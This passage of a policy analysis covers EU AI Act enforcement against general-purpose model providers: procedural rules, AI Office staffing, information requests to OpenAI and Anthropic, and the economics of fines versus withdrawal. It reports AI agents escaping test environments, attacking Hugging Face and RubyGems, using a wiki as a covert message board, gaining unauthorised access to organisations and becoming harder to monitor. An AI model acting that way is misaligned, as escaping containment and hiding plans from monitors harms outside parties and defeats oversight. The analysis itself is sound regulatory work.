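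The file might include a competitor's test results or a customer's complaint, so the Commission has good reason to keep parts of it from OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI's engineers know GPT-5 best and may be the only people who could spot a mistake in a test. If the relevant page is confidential, the outside advisers have one week to ask the Commission to release a version that OpenAI can see. The Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

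An adviser who goes to work for OpenAI or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The Regulation's rules on later jobs are stricter for OpenAI's advisers than for the Commission's own experts.

The Commission can also reopen a case it has closed, for example if OpenAI gave it misleading information or broke a binding commitment.

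### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine. If the violation continues, the five years start when it ends. Suppose OpenAI gives a misleading answer in March 2027. The Commission would normally have until March 2032, but if it demands more documents about the matter in March 2030, the five years restart and run until March 2035.

Any other step in the investigation also restarts the period, including a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings. CCIA Europe wanted a closed list of steps, and wanted them to pause the period instead of restarting it. The outer limit is ten years, so in this example the Commission could not fine OpenAI after March 2037 unless a court case had suspended the period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

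These rules also refer to periodic penalty payments. Uuk had asked the Commission to fill the Act's gap on these payments, but the final Regulation does not fill it.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Before enforcement began, the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027.

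That would bring the two units to about 111 people. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for general-purpose models alone. The compliance unit also covers other AI regulation, so the shortfall for general-purpose models may be larger than 49. The Office is also recruiting for its new duties on AI systems. In *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI under supervision.

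Money also limits the Office's work. In 2025 it had €46.5 million, while the British institute had started with £100 million, more than twice as much, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute that year. The two bodies do different work, but the Office has more to do because it must also handle complaints, write guidance and defend its decisions in court.

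The Office can get outside help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and the European Commission says his work will include model testing and evaluation. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Office still needs enough experts of its own to choose the tests and notice when a contractor has run one badly.

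The Office could also rely more on evaluators that providers let in. It plans an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and when a provider may delay or redact their findings.

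An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and see changes that a single test after release would miss. But after months of sharing offices with the people who built the model, the evaluator might become too friendly with them. The Commission raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Embedded evaluators could make the Office's work easier, but the Office would still need to be able to check their conclusions.

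In an open letter of November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations urged the EU to build this capacity because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Draft rules for AI systems

The Regulation covers only models. On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for cases about the AI systems it supervises directly, such as ChatGPT. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

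The draft is shorter and covers access to the file, procedural safeguards and limitation periods. Companies would again see the full evidence only through outside advisers. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Six investigative steps would restart this period, compared with four in the Regulation on models, but the total could not exceed ten years. The draft does not need to create inspection powers or daily penalties, because the Digital Omnibus added them to the AI Act.

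If the Commission investigated both the model GPT-5 and the system ChatGPT after the same incident, it would have to apply two sets of procedural rules. It would probably also need to track two limitation periods, since a demand for documents about GPT-5 might not restart the limitation period for ChatGPT.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's rules on file access and limitation periods. It calls for equal treatment on time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

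The institute had raised a similar concern about the rules for models in April. Uuk warned that companies that complained about their model provider might face higher prices, worse service or the loss of the model. Uuk asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The July Regulation protects "business secrets or other confidential information" but does not mention identities, so a small company whose product runs on GPT-5 would have to trust the Commission to keep its name from OpenAI.

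## August to December 2026: The first EU demands for information

When the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office had already been talking to providers for a year. In these technical compliance dialogues, companies explained how they assessed and reduced the risks of their models. Most of the relevant providers had also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. The Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the talks would continue and might intensify.

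Informal talks are quick if a company is willing. Its engineers can answer a follow-up question on the spot, while a formal request needs a legal basis, a stated purpose and a deadline. But in informal talks a company can leave an awkward question unanswered. It also risks less by giving a misleading answer, because Article 101 sets fines for misleading answers to formal requests and does not mention informal ones.

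### Letters to more than 30 companies

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed them two days later in an interview with the news site Euractiv, but did not name the recipients. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

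One set of questions covered copyright and transparency, and the other covered safety and security. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* applies the figure of 30 to the copyright questions only. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, and Virkkunen did not say how many.

The Commission sent the copyright requests partly to follow up with companies that had not cooperated. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published very little or nothing. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright.

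On safety, the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, against theft by people or by AI
- whether models run in environments they cannot break out of
- how much access outside evaluators get
- what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The question about escape comes from Virkkunen's later remarks to the scientific panel, as reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.

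The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term that elsewhere in EU law means a request a company may decline. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request if the first went unanswered, and could fine a company that ignored both. But Article 91 obliges a model provider to answer any request, so a company that ignored the first letter would arguably already have broken the law, even though the Commission seems to prefer to ask twice before imposing a fine.

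Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months. Cornelißen reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also said the requests had mainly gone to companies outside the informal talks. Starting with those companies was a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it also meant that a company could put off a binding demand by continuing to talk with the Commission. In mid-September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, although both had reported serious incidents by then.

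### The incidents that tested the Act

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share models and code. At the end of the month Anthropic said that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests, though its later account describes four cases. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to Euronext. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

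More cases came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an outside website, DseWiki, as a message board. Cornelißen places the site in Graz, Austria, while The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) calls it German, but both countries are in the EU. On 11 September researchers published details of how OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code, in May.

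Fortune (2026) reports that when the Commission announced its enforcement team at the end of July, it listed loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks the team would handle. The incidents fit both categories, but they were an awkward first case for a law about products. The agents had harmed people who were not using the product, and the best-known attacks had happened during the developers' own tests, before the Commission's powers began on 2 August.

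Reporting an incident late is easier to prove than failing to prevent one. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The Next Web, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they confirmed it publicly, according to Cornelißen. Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

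If OpenAI waited for weeks, the Commission may have a case based on the delay alone. OpenAI could answer that it had no duty to report this incident. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and messages on a small wiki may not qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a stronger example of a serious incident.

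### From talk of recalls to formal questions

On 11 September, in answer to a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents, Regnier warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". He also said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". But he announced no evaluation or measure, and the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. It would need to establish this before restricting any of them.

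Five days later Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took a more cooperative line in her annual State of the Union speech. According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026), she said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", meaning slow the development of the most powerful models.

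On 9 October, Virkkunen said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting the same day about models escaping control, whether people can still monitor them, and AI that improves itself. The experts warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. There has been no public sign of a qualified alert from the panel.

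By 12 October the Commission was willing to name companies. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. She suspected that some companies' warnings about human extinction were marketing, but said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission may find it harder to enforce the requests against the Chinese companies. In 2025 DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and a Chinese provider could argue the same about the AI Act.

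OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office sent its requests because it considered these documents insufficient, according to Luca Bertuzzi's Euronews article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The dialogue had therefore given the Office early warnings and some evidence, but not enough to judge what had gone wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent both companies its own demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, the day Euronews published the article.

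In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning, a spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers supervise agents partly by reading their written reasoning, so they may miss a plan to leave the test environment if the model does not write it down.

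### ENISA tests two models by invitation

On 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The companies appear to have given it access voluntarily, so this was probably not the first use of the power in Article 92.

The talks had begun in the spring, when the Commission could not yet demand access. Regnier said in May that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while discussions with Anthropic had not reached that stage, KFGO reports. Nobody had yet decided who would receive OpenAI's model. Regnier mentioned ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as candidates, according to The Decoder.

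Anthropic was under some pressure to make a similar offer. It had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA to discuss the risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to the IAPP, Regnier then said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once the Office's powers started in August. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic had offered ENISA access by June. The company may have had other reasons, but it knew it might soon have to provide access anyway, so the power in Article 92 may have helped secure the offer before it took effect.

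The legal basis affects what the Commission can do with the results. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation "in accordance with Article 92". If ENISA found that GPT-6 Astra readily attacked outside systems, the Commission could not rely on that finding alone to make OpenAI fix the problem. It would first need its own evaluation, perhaps by appointing ENISA's staff to repeat their work. ENISA's results would still help the Commission choose its tests, and OpenAI might act on them without a request.

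### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on the July incidents, because the incidents happened while the companies were testing models. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" when a company is still developing and testing a model.

The Act's text strongly supports the narrow reading. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models at this stage, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying argues that, under these definitions, the duties on documentation, testing, incident reports and security begin at release. A model that never leaves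 the company would then have no provider under the Act, however dangerous it was.

An unnamed Commission official took a middle position. "We won't enforce in the testing phase", the official told Euronews, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates around the world, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

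The comparison makes sense as policy, but the official's argument has a weak basis in the Act. Effects on the EU market are part of the definition of systemic risk, which determines which dangers a provider has to manage. But a model is placed on the market only when someone supplies it for distribution or use, regardless of its effects there, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face by losing control of it. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

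The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. A company must also tell the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can be well before release. These duties would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happened in the laboratory. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That argument relies on what the company failed to do and does not treat the escape itself as a release.

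Suppose OpenAI trains a model in January, loses control of it during a test in March and releases it in Europe in June. From June OpenAI is clearly the model's provider, and the Office can ask whether it properly assessed the risks from development, including whatever caused the escape. If OpenAI instead scraps the model in April, it never places that model on the market. OpenAI is still the provider of its other models, but the Act's duties apply to each model separately, so the Commission would have trouble finding a duty that OpenAI had breached. Zhang describes the models that escaped in July as internal ones that their developers did not intend to release. If that is right, the Commission has chosen one of the hardest cases for its first test.

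The exclusion does not cover tests of a model that is already on sale. GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for almost three weeks when one version of it took unauthorised actions during the British institute's test on 28 July. If OpenAI was offering that model in the EU, the Office could ask the company about its tendencies without first resolving the dispute over research.

The dispute also has less effect on document demands than on orders. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide models in Europe, so the Office can ask them for the information it needs to check whether they are complying. Both companies replied to its questions. A provider could still refuse to answer questions about an unreleased model, and the EU courts would then have to decide whether the Act applied.

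Legislators could settle the matter by naming development as a trigger in the law. Illinois's AI safety law does this, although Zhang notes that its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. In the EU, the Commission would have to propose an amendment, which would be hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's statement that the present rules are adequate.

### Escalation or more dialogue?

In November, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, the AI governance organisation The Future Society and the French AI safety centre CeSIA sent EU leaders an open letter calling for full enforcement. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with the rest of the "escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. They argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems outside human control had attacked European computers. Two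 members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency had already called for strong enforcement of AI rules.

The case for continuing the dialogue is that it has led both companies to tell the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, and to give ENISA access to powerful models. If they expect each disclosure to lead to a penalty, they may tell the Commission only what the law requires. Informal talks can also cover unreleased models, where the Commission's formal powers are weakest.

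That argument would be more convincing if the voluntary documents had been good enough for the Office. The Office can also enforce the rules without ending dialogue, and has continued talks after sending a formal request. Evaluations are the obvious next step, because the Office's documents about OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests all come from the companies themselves. Its own tests would give it something to compare with their answers. The British institute's simulated tests of both companies' models are a starting point.

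These incidents are weaker grounds for taking a model off the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's test environment, so closing the European market to OpenAI's products would not have stopped them. A requirement to isolate test machines properly and monitor agents as they work would address the problem more directly. The Commission could request this as a measure to reduce systemic risk, but only after an evaluation. Withdrawal would be easier to justify if the Office found the same behaviour in a product that Europeans use.

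### Where the cases stood in early December

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. By 6 December, the Commission had not publicly ordered an evaluation, requested a measure or fined any model provider.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Under the July rules, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, these proceedings could end in a fine. Once they were open, the Commission could no longer order interim measures under those rules, even if another agent escaped.

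The Commission might also struggle to fine providers for the July incidents. Their duties already applied then, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August, and EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the one available when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company had not corrected its risk assessment after that date, had reported a later incident too slowly, or had given misleading answers to the autumn requests.

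## Whether these powers matter more than fines

Nobody can yet compare fines with the Commission's other powers by their results under the AI Act. The argument that regulators' powers over documents, tests and market access matter more than one-off fines therefore rests on theory, company accounts and cases under other laws. It has five premises:

- A company can treat a fine as a price. The economists Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, suggested this after an experiment on parents who collected their children late.
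- The largest possible fine may be small beside the company's revenue. This premise rests mainly on the companies' own accounts. Christoph takes the opposite view and calls the AI Act's maximum fines "substantial penalties by any measure".
- Fines come late. Italy's fine on OpenAI, for example, came 19 months after the order against ChatGPT.
- Documents and tests reveal things that a fine cannot. Christoph argues that the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information, and the groups behind November's open letter want the EU to check what providers claim about themselves.
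- An order changes a company's conduct at once. Harshvardhan Pandit counts market restriction among the Act's strongest tools. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *The Benign Big Gun*, argue that regulators need the power to shut a business down because fines do not work on everyone.

### How a fine is supposed to deter

The standard economic theory of penalties comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from obeying it. If *Y* is the income from the offence, *p* the chance of punishment, *f* the fine and *U* the value the offender places on money, the expected benefit is

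*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

A company that cares only about the average result expects to gain *Y* − *pf* from breaking a rule, where *Y* is the money it saves, *p* is the chance of being fined and *f* is the fine. Suppose a provider with a turnover of $10 billion can save $200 million by skipping safety tests, and sees a 25 per cent chance that the Commission will find out and fine it. The fine would have to exceed $800 million to deter the company. The most the Act allows for a company of that size is $300 million, which gives an expected penalty of only $75 million.

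Although the Commission can't raise the maximum fine, it can increase the chance of detecting a violation. If document demands and the Commission's own tests raised that chance from 25 to 75 per cent, the expected penalty would triple to $225 million, and the company would be better off running the tests it was required to run. Much of the value of these two powers may therefore lie in making fines a stronger deterrent.

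Becker favoured fines wherever they were feasible. A fine moves money from the offender to everyone else, so society loses almost nothing beyond the cost of collecting it. Prison also makes the offender worse off, but it requires guards and buildings, and nobody receives what the prisoner loses. Withdrawing an AI model is more like prison, because the provider loses sales and the users lose the product, but no money reaches the people the model may have harmed.

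He also answered the complaint that fines put a price on breaking the law. He wrote that every punishment does, and that the price of stealing a car might be six months in jail. On this view a withdrawal also sets a price, which is the sales the company loses. A punishment deters offenders if the price is high enough and they expect to pay it.

Becker accepted that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the damage could exceed everything its provider owned. The AI Act's cap creates the same problem at a much lower level of harm, because the Commission can't match the fine to harm greater than 3 per cent of the provider's turnover.

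### The day-care experiment

Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. The contract did not mention any consequence for lateness.

For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of week five, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres changed nothing. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine.

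The table gives the average number of late collections per centre per week, worked out from the published figures for each centre.

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres that introduced a fine and stayed high after they dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not tell which was right.

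One explanation is that before the fine, parents who were late thought the teacher who stayed behind was doing them a favour, and they did not want to take advantage of it. Once there was a charge, they saw the extra time as a service they could buy as often as they liked.

The other explanation is that parents learned from the fine how strict the owner was. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often. A strict owner might even exclude the child. When the owner introduced a small fine, parents concluded that she was lenient and that the fine was the worst they could expect. The extra time was worth more than 10 shekels to them, so they came later. Dropping the fine did not make the owner seem stricter, which would explain why lateness stayed high.

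This second explanation is more useful for AI regulation. A regulator that can only issue fines has nothing worse to threaten. The Commission can also restrict models, so providers that it fines need not conclude that they have seen the worst. But if it fined the same company several times and never restricted a model, the company might reasonably conclude, like the parents, that nothing worse would follow.

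The experiment is weak evidence that fining an AI company would backfire. A large company's lawyers already count possible fines as a cost, and the company is unlikely to think the regulator is doing it a favour. Gneezy and Rustichini also accepted that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey, and those who faced a fine expected to be late less often. People do not always act as they say they will, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on a study of ten day-care centres. Becker offers a sounder version of the premise, which is that a fine fails if it is smaller than the offender's gain.

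### When losing a market costs more than the maximum fine

The maximum fine, three per cent of annual revenue, equals about 11 days of revenue for a company with steady sales (0.03 × 365 = 10.95).

If a provider earns a share *s* of its revenue in the EU, leaving the EU market costs it more than the maximum fine after about 11/*s* days. If that share is 20 per cent, this takes 55 days. Any provider that earns more than 3 per cent of its revenue in the EU would lose more revenue from a year's exclusion than it could be made to pay in a single fine.

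A request to withdraw one model would usually cost the provider much less, because customers can switch to its other models. If *w* is the share of EU sales that the provider loses after customers switch, the time becomes 11/(*s* × *w*) days.

| Share of revenue from the EU | Days if all EU sales stop | Days if a quarter of EU sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 219 | 876 |
| 10% | 110 | 438 |
| 20% | 55 | 219 |
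| 33% | 33 | 131 |

The right-hand column is probably closer to a real case, since many customers would switch to an older model, as Fable 5's users could in June. For a provider that can move most of its customers to a slightly weaker model, a withdrawal might have to last a year or more before it cost more than the maximum fine.

These figures compare a fine with lost sales, not lost profit. A provider that stops serving Europe also needs fewer computers. If it saved 50 cents for every dollar of lost sales, all the times in the table would double. The saving depends on its contracts. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion with six infrastructure partners over a decade, and that about 80 per cent of this either cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of use. But Anthropic has been short of capacity and has bought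 expensive computing time on short contracts. It could drop some of those contracts, or use the freed machines for customers elsewhere.

### How fast growth shrinks the fine

The cap depends on turnover "in the preceding financial year", but the Act does not say which event the year must precede. EU competition law uses similar words, and the courts normally take them to mean the last full year before the decision to fine. If the same reading applies here, the cap for a growing company is always based on a year when it was smaller. If its daily sales are now *g* times the average for that year, its sales will add up to the maximum fine in 11/*g* days.

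Anthropic is an extreme case. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue for the whole of 2025 was about $4.6 billion, according to Dina, so a fine decided in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, which is what Anthropic took in about every 18 hours in that third quarter.

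About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), so the EU's share that year was at most a third. At a hypothetical EU share of 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, losing the EU market would have cost Anthropic more than the maximum fine in less than four days.

But the Commission was unlikely to fine Anthropic in 2026, since it had not opened proceedings by early December. A fine in 2027 would be based on revenue for 2026, which reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion. The cap would then be about $1.5 billion, which is roughly 11 times as high as before and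 equal to about eight days of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Slower growth has a smaller effect. OpenAI's sales grew by 18 per cent from one quarter to the next, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). By the third quarter of a year, a company that kept growing at that rate would make sales equal to the maximum fine in about five days.

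A fine of $1.5 billion, the maximum, would not threaten Anthropic's survival, because the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But it would have more than tripled the company's operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, and managers would have to explain it to shareholders. Christoph's description of the fines as substantial is fair for most breaches, but it is harder to defend where a company could gain billions by releasing a model months before the model is safe.

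### Does it matter that fines come late?

A late fine cannot protect anyone from harm that happens in the meantime. But a company that expects a fine in three years still has a reason to comply now, and for a fast-growing provider the delay may even raise the maximum fine. However, the managers responsible may have left by then, and Gneezy and Rustichini note that in psychological research punishment works best when it is certain and immediate.

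Christoph describes how the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act against large online platforms. The relevant duties began in August 2023, and the Commission soon opened proceedings against X, then against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph believes that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings. He offers no measurements, and the platforms also knew that they could eventually be fined up to 6 per cent of turnover. The case therefore supports early document demands but does not show that they would have worked without the threat of fines.

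### Severe powers that regulators rarely use

Ayres and Braithwaite begin by observing that companies obey the law for different reasons. Some obey only when it is profitable, while others mostly want to do the right thing. Cynical companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades, while a regulator that mainly punishes will insult the willing ones and spend its money on lawsuits.

Their solution is to begin with persuasion, become tougher if the company cheats, and ease off again when it cooperates. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* draws this as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, where most regulatory activity takes place. Above it come a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, the suspension of a licence and finally its loss. A company that knows how far the regulator can go has a reason to settle while the measures are still mild.

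The phrase "benign big gun" comes from a study that sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. It described a group of regulators that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The broadcasting tribunal, whose method one lawyer described as "regulation by raised eyebrows", could close a station. The central bank could take over other banks, and the oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig.

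Braithwaite admits that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others. A regulator that never uses its powers may have frightened everyone into obeying, or it may be timid. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, abandons the big gun as a general theory, citing evidence that violence makes political movements less likely to succeed. Taking a product off the market is not violent, but the article gives a reason not to assume that a harsher threat always produces more cooperation.

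The AI Act's sequence of powers, from informal talks to a recall, is fairly close to the pyramid. If the theory is right, the Commission's power to remove models could matter a great deal even if it were never used, because the threat of removal would lead providers to answer questions more fully and agree to fixes sooner. That would also make the power's effect hard to prove.

Ayres and Braithwaite also give a reason other than deterrence for a power to close businesses. Inspectors told Braithwaite's team about nursing home owners who resented the government's demands so much that they let it shut them down rather than comply. A fine works only if someone is weighing costs and benefits. If nobody is, the regulator has to remove the danger directly. This could happen at an AI company whose leaders were convinced that they had to win a technological race whatever the consequences.

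### Would a provider believe the threat?

A threat deters a company only to the extent that the company believes it will be carried out. If a withdrawal would cost a provider ten times as much as the maximum fine, but the provider thinks the Commission is only a tenth as likely to order one as to impose that fine, the two threats deter it about equally.

Braithwaite saw this problem in agencies whose only real sanction was to revoke a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that it is politically impossible except in extraordinary cases, and the stations know it. He concluded that regulators also need smaller sanctions, so that they always have a next step the public will accept.

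The threat of withdrawing an AI model becomes less believable as more customers depend on it. When hospitals, banks and government offices rely on a model, withdrawing it would hurt so many people that the Commission will hesitate. The provider with the most European customers would lose the most from a withdrawal, but it also has the most reason to doubt it will happen. The threat is more believable in the first weeks after a release, before customers have built much on the model.

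The Commission could make its threat more believable with a narrow restriction. If it asked a provider to switch off a model's hacking-related functions in the EU, most customers would hardly notice, and other providers would see that the Commission was willing to act. Its spokesman's warning about recalls was easy to make, and providers may take it less seriously each month that the Commission only sends requests for information.

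### Why a provider might defy the Commission

The penalty for ignoring a withdrawal request is itself a fine, so a provider that would lose more from withdrawing its model than from the fine has a reason to ignore the request. Counting only sales, a provider with steady sales and 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU would be better off paying the maximum fine if it kept selling for more than 55 days. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the break-even point could come much sooner.

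This is a serious objection to ranking the Commission's orders above its fines, but it would be decisive only if companies cared about nothing beyond the next payment. They have other good reasons to obey. The Commission might try to fine them again, and their customers and partners might leave. According to Eastmoney, distribution partners such as Amazon and Google accounted for about 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025. These partners have large European businesses and would be reluctant to supply a model that the Commission had told its maker to withdraw.

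OpenAI's conduct in Italy is some evidence for this. It took ChatGPT offline there in 2023, although the penalty for refusing was again a fine, of up to 4 per cent of turnover under EU data protection law.

US export controls have much greater force because a chief executive can go to prison for violating them, whereas a company can pay a fine from its revenue. Anthropic's compliance in June doesn't show that the Commission could have shut down the same models as quickly.

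Daily penalties, which the EU has only for AI systems, would narrow this gap.

### Users and mistakes

If a regulator took an Anthropic model off the market, a French hospital's software that relied on it might stop working, whereas a fine would leave it running. Businesses would have to test a replacement and rewrite parts of their products, and some would pay more for a worse model. The regulator can reduce this disruption by giving notice, or by letting existing customers continue under supervision while it closes the model to new ones, though in an emergency it may not be able to do either.

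Whether a withdrawal is worth its cost depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and what else would reduce it. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that criminals will use a flaw in a model to do €5 billion of damage before the provider can fix it. The expected damage is €500 million, so a withdrawal that would cost users and the provider €300 million is better than doing nothing. But suppose the Commission could instead remove 80 per cent of the risk by restricting one function, at a cost of €30 million. The expected damage would fall to €100 million and the total cost would be €130 million, so the restriction would be better than the withdrawal.

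If the chance of an attack were only 2 per cent, the expected damage would be €100 million and the withdrawal would cost three times as much as it could save. The restriction would still be worthwhile, with a total cost of €50 million. Officials will rarely know whether the chance is 2 or 10 per cent, so if there is time, they should usually test the model before ordering a withdrawal.

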